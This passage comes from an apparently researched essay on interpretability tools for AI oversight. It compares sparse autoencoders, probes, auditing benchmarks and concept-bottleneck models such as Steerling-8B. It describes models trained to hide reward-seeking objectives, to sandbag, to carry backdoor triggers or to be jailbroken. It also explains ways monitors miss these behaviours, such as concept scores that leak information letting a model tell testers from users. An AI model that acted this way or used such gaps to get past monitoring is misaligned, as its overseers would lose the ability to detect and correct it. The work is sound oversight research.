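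*The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) objects to the strong version, that all perceptual systems arrive at the same structure. "Umwelt" is a biologist's term for the world as a particular animal perceives it. The paper accepts that brains and artificial networks share some representations, but argues that systematic differences between perceptual systems contradict that claim.

Two networks can share a method without sharing its parts, much as flies and mice have very different eyes but share some of the genes that build them. Researchers had disagreed about whether networks trained on modular addition (clock arithmetic) all learn the same solution. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) found that networks with different circuits used the same abstract algorithm, and traced the disagreement partly to researchers comparing networks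 at different levels. Similarly, an overseer who finds no matching deception feature in a new model may be looking for the same part when the models share only the strategy.

### Inherited or convergent

A match between a base model and its fine-tuned version can be explained by descent, as Darwin explained homology, because the fine-tuned model inherited the base model's weights. Separately trained models have no common ancestor, though they share much of their training text, so a match between them looks more like convergence, as Olah suggested. The transfer results for ordinary probes fit this difference, and so does a 2024 experiment that Tsatsos cites. In it, MacDiarmid and colleagues trained models to misbehave when they met a trigger. Directions that revealed the trigger worked across models with different hidden goals, but only if the models shared a base model.

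Some models derive from more than one earlier model. DeepSeek's distilled models, for example, inherited their weights from Qwen or Llama and then learned from text written by R1. The nearest biological case is probably a bacterium that inherits most of its genes from its parent and picks up others from an unrelated species. The comparison is loose, because the distilled models received examples of R1's behaviour but none of its weights.

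Evolution preserves principles of brain organisation along lines of descent, which makes comparisons between species informative. Artificial networks have a different kind of history, so *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) concludes that comparative methods from evolutionary neuroscience "would need to be substantially reformulated" before researchers could apply them to these networks.

A feature can be a useful alarm without being homologous to a feature in another model. Someone who wants to keep flying animals out of a barn has to consider both bats and birds, even though their wings evolved separately. But an anatomist who knows that a bat's wing is a mammal's forelimb can predict that it has an upper arm bone, two forearm bones and a set of finger bones. Knowing only that it is a wing would not be enough to predict these, since insects have wings too. Similarly, a convergent deception feature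 in an unrelated model may detect the right behaviour, but it has no common origin with the original feature. The overseer therefore can't assume that the threshold, the false alarms or the effect of deleting the feature will be the same, and has to measure each again.

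## Which kind of vocabulary catches more in practice?

Researchers can compare fixed and discovered vocabularies by giving both the same task and counting the errors, without deciding which features in one match features in the other. In most published comparisons, the task is to detect a concept that people have already named. In a few, an investigator has to find out what is wrong with a model without knowing what to look for.

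### Detecting a concept people can name

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 datasets of texts labeled with the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a named athlete plays basketball or whether a tweet is happy. They ran Gemma 2 9B on the texts and trained two kinds of probe on the activations at the last token. Ordinary probes used the whole activation, while SAE probes used only the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average values differed most between positive and negative examples.

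An SAE probe combines the two approaches, because its features are discovered but labelled examples determine which ones it uses. Kantamneni and colleagues expected this to help when examples were few or unreliable, since a probe limited to a handful of meaningful features is less able to learn accidental patterns in the data.

To avoid picking a winner by luck, Kantamneni and colleagues chose the method with the highest AUC on a validation set, then measured it on separate test examples. This imitates someone who has to choose a method before seeing the test data. They did this once with five ordinary methods and again with SAE probes as an additional option. If the SAE probes contributed anything new, the second result should have been better.

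With up to 1,024 training examples, the procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test performance fell slightly. The researchers also reduced the number of examples to as few as two and varied the share of positive examples from 5 to 95 per cent. SAE probes did not improve average performance at any setting. They also did no better than logistic regression when the researchers corrupted up to half of the training labels.

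SAE probes often performed worse than ordinary probes on eight further datasets whose test texts differed systematically from the training texts. One feature, labelled as detecting mentions of living rooms, had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 after the researchers translated them into French. The feature responded to the English phrase, which was not clear from its label.

Some earlier results had favoured SAEs. In 2024 Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset, using each feature's highest value anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2 to 19.6 per cent. They then built an ordinary probe that could also read the whole text:

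score = a₁(v·h₁) + a₂(v·h₂) + …

Here h₁, h₂ and so on are the activations at successive tokens, and v is the direction for the concept. The weights a₁, a₂ and so on add up to 1, and a second learned direction, q, determines them by giving more weight to tokens with a large q·h. Adding this probe to the comparison cut the SAE probes' share of wins to 8.7 per cent. A later post, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, describes a recurring pattern in which promising SAE results disappeared once the researchers found a strong enough baseline.

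Gallifant and colleagues (2025) reported better results for SAE probes on safety-relevant datasets, but they too compared SAE probes with ordinary probes that read a single token. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, warns against attributing the whole disagreement to this single-token comparison, because the studies also differed in their features, classifiers and baselines.

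### Harmful requests and new jailbreaks

*Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, tested probes on a task closer to oversight, recognising prompts from users who want help with something harmful. Some of the prompts contained jailbreaks, passages written to get around a model's safeguards. The team trained the probes on 4,046 prompts with one set of jailbreaks, then tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. The test prompts also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as one asking the model to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

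An ordinary probe was almost perfect on both the training prompts and the new jailbreaks. The best single SAE feature could not fit the training prompts. A probe with about 20 features fitted them well but did noticeably worse on the new jailbreaks, although the team had expected it to generalise better. Training the SAEs further on chat text closed about half the gap. A probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction ĥ also did worse on the new prompts than one trained on the activation h, so the residual must have contained some of the information about harmful intent.

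The team decided to do less research on SAEs. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected to the reasoning. Marks argued that the experiment tested a claim about classifiers, that they generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts. If that claim is false, even a perfect SAE might not produce sparse probes that generalise better than ordinary ones. Marks would consider it fairer to test whether SAEs help when people read the feature labels and remove features that should not affect the decision.

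A member of the team replied that this experiment was only one factor in the decision, along with several failed applications and known defects such as absorption. They would have been satisfied if SAE probes had performed almost as well as ordinary ones. But the gap was large enough to suggest that the SAE had not captured the right concept, either because the SAE was poor or because the model has no single concept of harmful intent.

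In the discussion that Marks joined, another reader defended SAEs by arguing that the benchmark uses a human definition of harmful intent, while the model may use a slightly different category, which the reader called "schmarmful" intent. An SAE that found the model's own category would score lower on the benchmark even though it described the model correctly. The reader suggested testing instead which method better predicts what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse. This is a reasonable defence of SAEs as a way to study models. It is a weaker defence of using them for monitoring, because an overseer who wants to stop harmful requests needs the human category.

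### Steering, and a fixed dictionary as the yardstick

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested whether features can control a model as well as detect something in it. It took 500 concepts for each test from the labels of existing SAE features for two Gemma 2 models. A language model wrote examples with and without each concept, and 144 of these were enough to train the supervised methods. The detection test included difficult negative examples that used a related word in another sense.

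In the steering test, each method had to make the model mention a concept while it answered an unrelated instruction. A language model rated the answer from 0 to 2 for the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency, and the overall score was the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5. Any rating of 0 makes the whole score 0, as when a model talks about the Golden Gate Bridge but ignores the question.

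For steering, asking the model to include the concept worked best, followed by fine-tuning. For detection, one of the best methods was to take the difference between the average activations with and without the concept, which is also how persona vectors are computed. SAEs were not competitive on either test, even though the concepts came from their own labels.

But the labels may have been part of the problem, since a test based on a wrong label penalises a feature for failing to match a concept it never represented. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, relabelled features for Gemma 2 9B using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their own posts. They labelled a feature "baseball", for example, if it was active on most posts with that tag and on few others. They also kept only features with a measurable influence on the model's output,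 and chose a steering strength for each one, whereas AxBench had used one value for all. With these changes, the SAEs came close to AxBench's reference score for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute, but not to the score for prompting.

This result suggests that the dictionary contained more useful features than its automatic labels indicated, but finding them relied on a list of human tags. Jørgensen and Hansen tested only the best matches between tags and features, so they do not show that an SAE has a good feature for every concept an overseer might look for.

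Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, used a fixed vocabulary as the standard for a discovered one. They studied how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". Earlier research had shown that the model keeps track of the recipient's name, the giver's name and which name comes first. Makelov and colleagues made a direction for each possible value of these attributes. For Mary as the recipient, it was

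u(Mary) = mean of h when Mary is the recipient − mean of h over all sentences

To change the recipient to Alice, they added u(Alice) − u(Mary) to the activation. They counted the edit as successful if the model's next word matched the one it produced with an activation from a real sentence about Alice. The SAE edits had to achieve the same result by removing or adding at most two features.

SAEs of the original design did much worse than the fixed dictionary, but two newer designs, TopK and gated SAEs, were competitive with it. The newer designs did particularly well when Makelov and colleagues chose the features that worked best for each edit, regardless of what they seemed to mean. However, the researchers had trained these SAEs on sentences of exactly this kind, and the original design did even worse when trained on general web text. They also acknowledge that they imposed the three attributes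 themselves. A discovered vocabulary can therefore rival a fixed one on a known task if people choose its training text with that task in mind, but they cannot do this for a danger they have not thought of.

### Finding what nobody had listed

SAEs have a better record when people use them to look for surprises. The DeepMind team learned from its SAE features that its harmful and harmless training prompts were formatted differently, for instance in whether they ended with brackets. The team removed these differences, which probably also made the ordinary probe more reliable, because it could have learned to detect brackets instead of harm.

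Kantamneni and colleagues similarly found that a feature responding mainly to punctuation separated ChatGPT's writing from human writing with an AUC of 0.82, because the ChatGPT texts in the dataset more often ended with a full stop and the human ones with a space. Another feature seemed to detect ungrammatical sentences but often disagreed with the labels in CoLA, a standard grammar dataset. Labels chosen by a vote of three language models differed from CoLA's on a quarter of the 1,000 sentences checked.

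The researchers also found both problems using logistic regression, by looking at the texts on which it was most active or disagreed with the labels. But on the mislabelled sentences, the SAE's single grammar feature was considerably more accurate than logistic regression trained on the original labels. The wrong labels had affected the direction that logistic regression learned, whereas the SAE had learned its feature without labels. An overseer could benefit in the same way when some examples of deception are mislabelled, if the SAE has a suitable feature.

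The best-known test of discovery on a dangerous model is a blind auditing game that Marks and colleagues ran at Anthropic in 2025. They trained a model to pursue high scores from the programs that rated its answers, even when this did not serve the user, and to conceal that objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), three teams found the objective. Those three could examine the model's internals and its training data, while the fourth could only converse with it.

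The successful teams' tools included SAEs, but the game does not show how much the SAEs contributed. Searching the training data by meaning also worked well, and Marks later took this as a sign that fewer tasks require interpretability than it had seemed. Taylor and colleagues ran a second game in 2025 in which the hidden behaviour was sandbagging, and conversation alone was not enough to identify the sandbagging models.

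Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave in unrelated conversations. This effect, called emergent misalignment, surprised the field. To explain it, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI compared SAE features before and after such training in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They found several features for badly behaved characters, including one for a toxic persona, and adjusting that feature changed how much the model misbehaved. "Toxic character" is an ordinary concept, but nobody had listed its connection to insecure code. Sheshadri and colleagues cite the paper as an example of SAEs exposing problematic behaviour.

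### Which tools help an auditor?

Human auditing games are hard to repeat, because a team that has learned the answer cannot play the same game again. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built a benchmark in which an AI agent investigates. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours each, such as flattery, loyalty to Russia's interests or a dislike of AI regulation. Some copies learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from invented documents that described it. The researchers then trained each copy not to confess, using one of two methods, which produced 56 models.

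In each condition, the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model and use one additional tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran every combination of tool and model 16 times.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
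| Writing the user's next message, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Putting words in the model's mouth, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automatic auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

None of the three best tools reads activations. SAEs gave little benefit for any type of model. On the models that were easiest to audit, the five tools that use activations raised success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average, and activation oracles and one form of steering did best. On models with the more effective training against confession, the investigator did slightly worse with these five tools than with chat alone.

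One exception was a model with the hidden dislike of AI regulation, where the investigator found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat and in 8 of 16 with an SAE. The SAE returned features related to AI governance and criticism of government, which led the investigator to ask about AI policy. The investigator succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 with each of two of the tools that do not use activations.

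Finding a relevant feature did not always lead the investigator to a correct guess. One model secretly wrote programs that recognised the test cases and returned the expected answers. The SAE's output included a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, a good clue, but the investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools often produced relevant evidence that the investigator ignored, misread or lost among irrelevant results. A more capable investigator might get more out of the same features.

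The SAE's task was also harder than it may appear. Sheshadri and colleagues used a published dictionary, so its categories were fixed before they implanted the behaviours. They took the features from 50 general questions, so a behaviour that appears only in special circumstances may have barely shown up in the answers.

*Pando* (2026) raises a more general problem with such benchmarks. If an auditor can ask unlimited questions, the model may reveal its secret in conversation, and then nobody can tell what the internal tools added. Karvonen and colleagues point out that results on implanted behaviours depend heavily on how researchers trained the model and may not carry over to behaviours that arise naturally. For those natural behaviours, they found no benefit from SAE labels or decoders.

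### SAEs against simple retrieval

Balasubramanian and Feizi provide the most direct comparison of discovery methods. Their retrieval method, HARP, covered the main subjects of a passage better than either SAE labels or an activation oracle. Between 24 and 31 per cent of the oracle's proposed concepts were near-duplicates, compared with under 10 per cent for SAEs and HARP.

They also compared the three on other tasks, all with Gemma 2 9B. The detection and steering tests used ten AxBench concepts. In the detection test, the SAE included the feature whose label defined each concept.

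| Task | SAE | Activation oracle | HARP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a concept (AUC) | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Detecting it among close look-alikes (AUC) | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Steering (overall score) | 0.02 | Not tested | 0.20 |
| Finding a model's secret word | 51% | 80% | 73% |
| Finding what gender a model assumes its user to be | 72% | 91% | 94% |

The oracle scored highest on secret words, where guesses with a related meaning, such as "music" for "song", also counted. HARP needed only one search of its database for this task and took the common theme of the passages it found. Balasubramanian and Feizi regard SAEs and oracles as compressed databases of their training text, and think the single search shows that most of the oracle's success on secrets came from retrieval.

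HARP is partly a probing method. To detect a concept, it generates 25 contrasting pairs of sentences and takes the difference between their activations, much as people do when they build probes from examples. Its good detection scores are therefore further evidence for probes. The discovery test also has a limitation for oversight, because Balasubramanian and Feizi averaged the activations over a whole passage and asked what the passage was about, which anyone could find out by reading it. A method that does very well on this test might still miss a plan that the text does not mention.

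### Known and unknown concepts

In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) propose that SAEs do badly when a known concept is the input to a task and well when an unknown concept is the output. This rule would explain many of these results.

Their explanation for the failures is that an SAE computes its features from the activation, so the features cannot contain more information about a concept than the activation does. A probe that reads the activation directly therefore starts with an advantage. In steering, instructions have an advantage because developers have already trained models to follow them. But an SAE can supply a list of candidate concepts, which a probe cannot. Errors also matter less when a researcher is looking for candidates than when they are building a detector. If a feature misses half the headlines about protests, a detector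 built on it misses them too, but a researcher who got the idea of protests from the feature can test that idea on all the headlines by other means.

Peng and colleagues give two main examples of success, one of which is their own study. In that study, they trained an SAE on news headlines and picked the features that best predicted readers' clicks. The resulting hypotheses were more often statistically significant than those from topic models or from asking a language model directly. In the other example, Anthropic researchers used a close relative of SAEs to study how a model adds 36 and 59. They found a feature for adding roughly 40 and roughly 50 and another for a units digit of 5, which together give 95. Hardly anyone would have thought to train a probe for either feature.

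The rule explains the results on the 113 datasets, the new jailbreaks and AxBench, where people named the concept first. It also fits the formatting differences that the DeepMind team discovered, the mislabelled sentences in CoLA and the toxic persona.

It fits two results on known concepts less well. The SAEs that Makelov and colleagues trained for a single task were competitive with a fixed dictionary, and Jørgensen and Hansen got good steering for concepts that people had tagged. In both cases researchers used their knowledge of the task to train the SAE or choose its features, so SAEs handle known concepts better when people adapt them to those concepts. Peng and colleagues are more cautious about known concepts in the version of their paper for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference. In the original title they advised against using SAEs on known concepts, but in the new abstract they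 write only that SAEs "may be less effective" there.

The results on unknown concepts are a more serious problem for SAEs. Auditors in Sheshadri and colleagues' benchmark did not know what they were looking for, and SAEs hardly helped them. HARP was better than SAEs at naming the subjects of a passage, and the activation oracle was better at finding secret words. Logistic regression pointed to the same dataset faults as SAEs did. SAEs may still be better at discovery than at detection, but these results count against the claim that they are the best tool for discovery. An overseer with a limited budget would need to know whether they are.

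The difference may be partly due to how much guidance the researchers had. In the headline study, they used click data to choose which of thousands of features to read. OpenAI's researchers could look for features that changed during fine-tuning. An auditor who receives a finished model may have neither an outcome to predict nor an earlier version to compare it with, and would then have to judge from the labels which features are suspicious.

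Marks describes a case that fits neither half of the rule, in which people know the concept but have no examples that isolate it. The "human simulator" in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* is one example, because it gives the same answers as an honest reporter wherever people can check them. With readable features, an overseer might recognise the part of the model that represents people's opinions and remove it. Marks estimates that only about 35 per cent of the expected value of interpretability comes from discovering unanticipated problems, and that most of the rest comes from cases like this one.

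Marks and colleagues had tried a simple version with a classifier that judged people's professions from short biographies and used gender as a shortcut. They removed features related to gender, without using any examples that separated gender from profession, and the classifier stopped relying on gender. Deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well, so the task was easier than it had seemed. A member of the DeepMind team also doubted that such cases would be common, since developers willing to put this much effort into interpretability could collect better examples instead.

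### What developers use

Published examples from companies follow the same division only loosely:

| Tool | Use | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Probes for harmful intent | Google DeepMind's experiments, with live monitoring as a suggested use | Fixed |
| SAE probes for personal information | In production at Rakuten | Discovered features for a fixed target |
| Watchlist of SAE features | Review of transcripts from Claude Mythos Preview | Discovered features that people selected |
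| Emotion probes | Assessment of Mythos Preview | Fixed |
| Activation verbalizers and NLAs | Investigation of particular episodes in Claude models | Free text |

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind were surprised at how well ordinary probes worked, and they expect that developers could use them to monitor frontier models with little compute. A probe needs one dot product per token, or about 3,600 multiplications in Gemma 2 9B. Running an SAE with 131,000 features on the same activation takes about 470 million. A monitor that needs only 16 of those features can skip most of this computation if the SAE uses ReLU or JumpReLU, because it can calculate each feature separately. With TopK, it has to calculate all of them to find the largest.

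SAE features can therefore take little enough compute for live use once people know which ones they want. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) cites a report from the same year by the interpretability company Goodfire on using SAE probes in production at Rakuten, a Japanese internet company. The probes are meant to detect personal information, a category people defined long before anyone trained the SAE.

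A misleading label only wastes some time for Anthropic's reviewers of Mythos Preview, because they can check the transcript. When a filter blocks requests from the public, no one reviews each decision, and a false alarm means refusing someone who did nothing wrong. The filter's developers need to know its error rate in advance, and to measure it they need labelled examples of what they intend to block, even if the features came from an SAE.

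## Can a fixed core and a discovered remainder be combined?

Rakuten's monitor combines the two kinds of vocabulary after training, by using discovered features to detect something people had already defined. Developers can also combine them earlier, by building a fixed list of concepts into the model and leaving room for whatever the list omits.

### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced the concept bottleneck for classifiers in 2020. Their design turns an input into scores for concepts that people have labelled, then predicts the answer from those scores alone. A bird classifier, for example, might name the species from its scores for wing colour and beak shape. Training combines two losses, one for wrong concept scores and one for wrong answers. A person can see which concepts led to an answer, correct a score and watch the answer change.

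However, a score can carry information beyond the concept it is named for, a fault called leakage. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) gives an example in which a model scores handwritten digits on two concepts, whether the digit is a 4 and whether it is a 5. The scores were far more useful for a further task than the true labels were. Each score is a probability that depends on how far the image lies from the boundary between, say, "a 4" and "not a 4". A 9 might score 0.2 for "4" and a 0 might score 0.001, so the score also helps to tell 9s from 0s.

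*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as

leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

where H is uncertainty in bits, y is the answer, c is the yes-or-no concept and ĉ is its score. Suppose a model behaves differently towards testers and ordinary users, who are equally common. Its "deception" score is 0.03 for testers and 0.01 for users, and both count as "no". The "no" alone leaves one bit of uncertainty about how the model will behave, and the exact score removes it, so the leakage is one bit. An overseer would see a low deception score in both cases, while the rest of the model could use it to tell who is asking.

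*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) distinguishes this kind of leakage from another, in which the score for one concept carries information about other concepts. The second kind makes scores harder to interpret but can help the model when some of them are wrong.

Rounding the concept scores to yes or no is one remedy for leakage. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) used artificial data whose concept labels were designed to carry no information about the answer. A classifier that received the exact scores was still very accurate, which could only be due to leakage. Accuracy fell when the classifier received only the rounded scores. But rounding also hides real uncertainty, since 0.55 and 0.99 both become "yes". The researchers recovered some of that uncertainty by averaging many rounded predictions.

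A bottleneck also does badly if its list of concepts leaves out something the task needs. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) adds a side channel that carries unnamed information past the concepts. During training, the researchers randomly switch it off so that the model learns to use the concepts where it can. The channel mainly helped with classes that the concepts could not predict. But if a person corrects a concept score, the side channel does not change and may still carry the original error. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) treats such a channel as another place where leakage can occur.

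In 2024 Aya Abdelsalam Ismail and colleagues extended bottlenecks to generative models. They added an unnamed channel and a loss that pushed its directions toward right angles with those of the named concepts. Ismail later led the design of Steerling-8B, a language model from Guide Labs that applies the same idea to a much longer list of concepts.

### A list drawn from text

Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs described Steerling-8B in August 2026. They needed concept labels for more than a trillion tokens of training text, so they built a system called Atlas to draw up a list of concepts and label the text with them.

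To build Atlas, the team split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages. A language model gave each passage free-form tags for its subject, purpose, tone and minor details. Removing duplicates left about 14 million tags. The team turned each tag into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and used K-Means to group the tags into 80,000 clusters. A language model rated how well the tags in each cluster belonged together, and the team discarded about 17,000 that scored too low. The language model then named and described the remaining clusters, and the team merged near-duplicates.

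This left about 33,600 concepts. The team added fixed lists of about 80 tones, 38 kinds of reference to demographic groups and 8 labels relevant to alignment, for a total of 33,732. They trained a smaller model to apply the labels and ran it on the whole training corpus.

Steerling's list is therefore fixed relative to the model, but most of it was discovered in text. Its makers had to choose the number of clusters and a quality cut-off for them, much as pheneticists chose a coefficient and a clustering rule, though Madsen and colleagues do not draw that comparison. The corpus also shaped the list, and 38 per cent of the concepts belong to science. Eight alignment labels are very few for an overseer, given that Natarajan and colleagues trained probes for 16 kinds of deception alone.

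Steerling learned its named concepts from the smaller model's labels, which are approximate. A language model rated these labels on a scale from 1 (absent) to 5 (central to the passage). The average was 2.94, where 3 means "moderately present".

Guide Labs also tested whether the names make sense to people. For each concept, the researchers listed the words most typical of its passages, using

lift = frequency of the word in the concept's passages / frequency of the word in all passages

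If "goalkeeper" is one word in 2,000 in passages about football and one in 200,000 overall, its lift is 100. Nine people saw only such word lists, for 100 concepts, and named what the words had in common. They found a recognisable concept in 55 per cent of cases and called 17 per cent incoherent or noisy. Eight people then rated names for 34 of the concepts without knowing where each name came from:

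| Source of the name | Mean fit (1–5) |
|---|---|
| Atlas | 3.98 |
| Another person | 3.50 |
| A concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| A nearby concept in a library classification | 2.08 |

Atlas names beat the human ones in about 62 per cent of direct comparisons. This is good evidence that a language model can name groups of passages at least as well as people. But the raters judged names against words from the passages, not against anything inside Steerling, and they saw about one concept in a thousand.

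### Known, unknown and residual

Just before Steerling chooses words, a concept module splits each token's activation h into three parts:

h = known + unknown + residual

The known part is a weighted sum of directions for the 33,732 named concepts, and the unknown part is a weighted sum of directions for 101,196 further concepts that the model discovers during training. The residual is whatever remains. In the final version, at most 32 named and 128 unknown concepts are active for any token.

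The last step of the model is linear, so each part makes an exact contribution to the score of every possible next word. If W is the direction for a word, then

word score = known·W + unknown·W + residual·W

Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* says that this module "forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts", but the equation alone doesn't do that. The residual is defined as h minus the other two parts, so the three parts add up to h. The model can still pass anything to the output that it could before, so the training has to make the named part useful.

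One loss teaches the model to detect the named concepts. The labels apply to whole passages, so training first combines the scores of individual tokens:

passage score = 1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)(1 − k₃)…

Three tokens with scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 give the passage a score of 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. A single high-scoring token is enough to give the passage a high score.

A reconstruction loss trains the unknown concepts to reproduce the part of h that the correct known concepts do not account for. An independence loss penalises correlation between the known and unknown parts so that they do not describe the same thing, but it detects only linear relationships. If x is equally often −1, 0 and 1, then x and x² are uncorrelated, even though x determines x². Madsen and colleagues argue that linear independence is what they need, because the model adds the parts together to choose a word. However,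 it does not guarantee that an overseer will find no trace of a known concept in the unknown part.

The team also randomly deleted the residual during training so that the model would rely on it less. To limit leakage, they often replaced the model's named scores with the correct labels, which can't carry hidden information. They phased this out in the later stages because correct labels aren't available when people use the model. The next-word loss could then push extra information into the named scores. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" score that also encodes gender. The sum would still be exact even though the score's name didn't describe everything it encoded.

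They tracked four measures through the stages of training:

| Measure | After pretraining | After mid-training | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in detecting named concepts (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Overlap of known and unknown parts (lower is better) | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |
| Concept contribution (higher is better) | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Fit between names and the words they promote, 1–5 (higher is better) | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

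None of these measures how much information a named score carries beyond its label. The overlap also nearly doubled during instruction training, the stage that turns the model into an assistant. Madsen and colleagues suggest that concepts may appear differently in instructions and answers than in ordinary text. An overseer would monitor the assistant, so this increase in overlap matters more than the earlier improvement.

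### How much do the named concepts contribute?

The measure called concept contribution is

(|known·W| + |unknown·W|) / (|known·W| + |unknown·W| + |residual·W|)

averaged over many predictions. Suppose that for one word the known term has size 2, the unknown term 7 and the residual term 1. The concept contribution is 9/10, or 90 per cent, but the named concepts supply only 2/10, or 20 per cent.

Steerling's final figure of 0.893 could therefore describe a model that relies mostly on named concepts or one that hardly uses them. Madsen and colleagues report only this combined figure, not the separate shares of the known and unknown parts. The release announcement, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B*, also combines supervised and discovered concepts in its figure of over 84 per cent. Because the three terms are exact, anyone with the model can calculate the split, and overseers should ask for it.

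Taking absolute values can also hide cancellation between terms. If the known term is +6, the unknown term −5 and the residual +1, the concept contribution is 11/12, or 92 per cent. But the word's final score is only 2, so the residual supplies half of the score while accounting for 8 per cent of the measure.

People have to interpret the unknown concepts after training, as they do with the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* does this by finding the words that each concept's direction promotes most, and shows a sample of 50. This works best for concepts associated with particular words. A concept for withholding information, for example, might not promote any particular word.

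### What the design costs

Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without a concept module at several sizes, over a roughly thousandfold range of computing power. In models that generate text from left to right, ten times the compute reduced the loss by about 13 per cent without the module and 15 per cent with it. They caution that the steeper improvement partly reflects a handicap at small sizes, since the module makes up 89 per cent of the parameters in their smallest model but only 4 per cent in Steerling. The results are good evidence that the module's harm to performance does not grow with scale within the range they tested.

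All four interpretability measures also improved with compute, but the forecasts for Steerling itself were less consistent. A formula based on compute predicted an overlap of 2.16 between the known and unknown parts, while one based on model size and training data predicted 0.62. The actual overlap before instruction training was 1.55, better than the first forecast but worse than the second.

Steerling averaged 51.6 per cent on seven standard tests, while six open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much compute, averaged about 58. The gap was wider after instruction training, when Steerling scored 33.6 per cent and five comparable models averaged about 45. Because the models differ in training data as well as compute, these gaps do not show how much the concepts themselves lower the scores. A Steerling of the same size without the concept module would be a better comparison.

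Removing the residual during training does clearer harm. In a trial with a smaller model, it reduced accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings, from about 36 to 31 per cent, where guessing gives 25, so the team kept the residual. Guide Labs reported in its announcement that deleting the residual from the finished Steerling made little difference on several tests. Both results can be true, because a model may depend on the residual more during training than afterwards.

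All these results come from Guide Labs itself. A forum post about the release, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that training activations to match labels could make a model look interpretable without the concepts having a real effect on its decisions. This objection is too strong for the last step, where changing a named concept's term changes the word scores by a known amount. Steering tests also showed some effect on the text Steerling wrote. Steering at first failed for about a third of the concepts tested, so the team added training on responding to them, and the model's scores for expressing a chosen concept in fluent text improved.

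The objection is stronger for earlier steps. The concept module comes after all 32 layers of the network, so the model may have decided long before the module describes the result. If the model decides in layer 15 to conceal a mistake, the module might show only "polite tone" and "software testing" as the model writes the misleading sentence. Madsen and colleagues accept that their method does not make the whole model understandable.

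### Discover candidates, then define them

Developers can also combine the approaches without changing how they train the model. Peng and colleagues assign SAEs to unknown concepts and other methods to known ones, which suggests using the two in sequence. First, an unsupervised method produces candidate concepts. People then choose one, write a definition, collect fresh examples and train a probe, whose error rate outsiders can check.

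Xiang, Zhang and Mao (2026) give an example with images in *S²COPE*. They trained a model to describe unlabelled photographs and used a second model to score how much better each description matched its own photograph than other photographs. "An animal" scores poorly because it fits many photographs, while "a heron with a yellow beak" scores well. Over ten rounds, the first model learned to write more of the kind of description that scored highly.

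They then applied it to photographs of skin lesions. Many photographs of harmless lesions contained coloured calibration patches, so a classifier could learn to treat a patch as a sign that a lesion was harmless. The descriptions revealed the patches. Xiang and colleagues found that 95.5 per cent of the photographs flagged by the new concept contained a patch, and that it flagged 83.4 per cent of all the photographs with patches. After they removed the flagged photographs and retrained the classifier, its error rate on malignant lesions with patches fell from 74.9 to 59.9 per cent.

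The classifier still got most of these lesions wrong after the problem had been found and defined. Other researchers already knew about the patches, which made the discovery easy to verify. The concepts also came from photographs, not from a model's activations. Xiang and colleagues mention a closer parallel to oversight, a 2026 method called M-CBM, which uses an SAE to extract features from a trained classifier and another model to name them and label examples.

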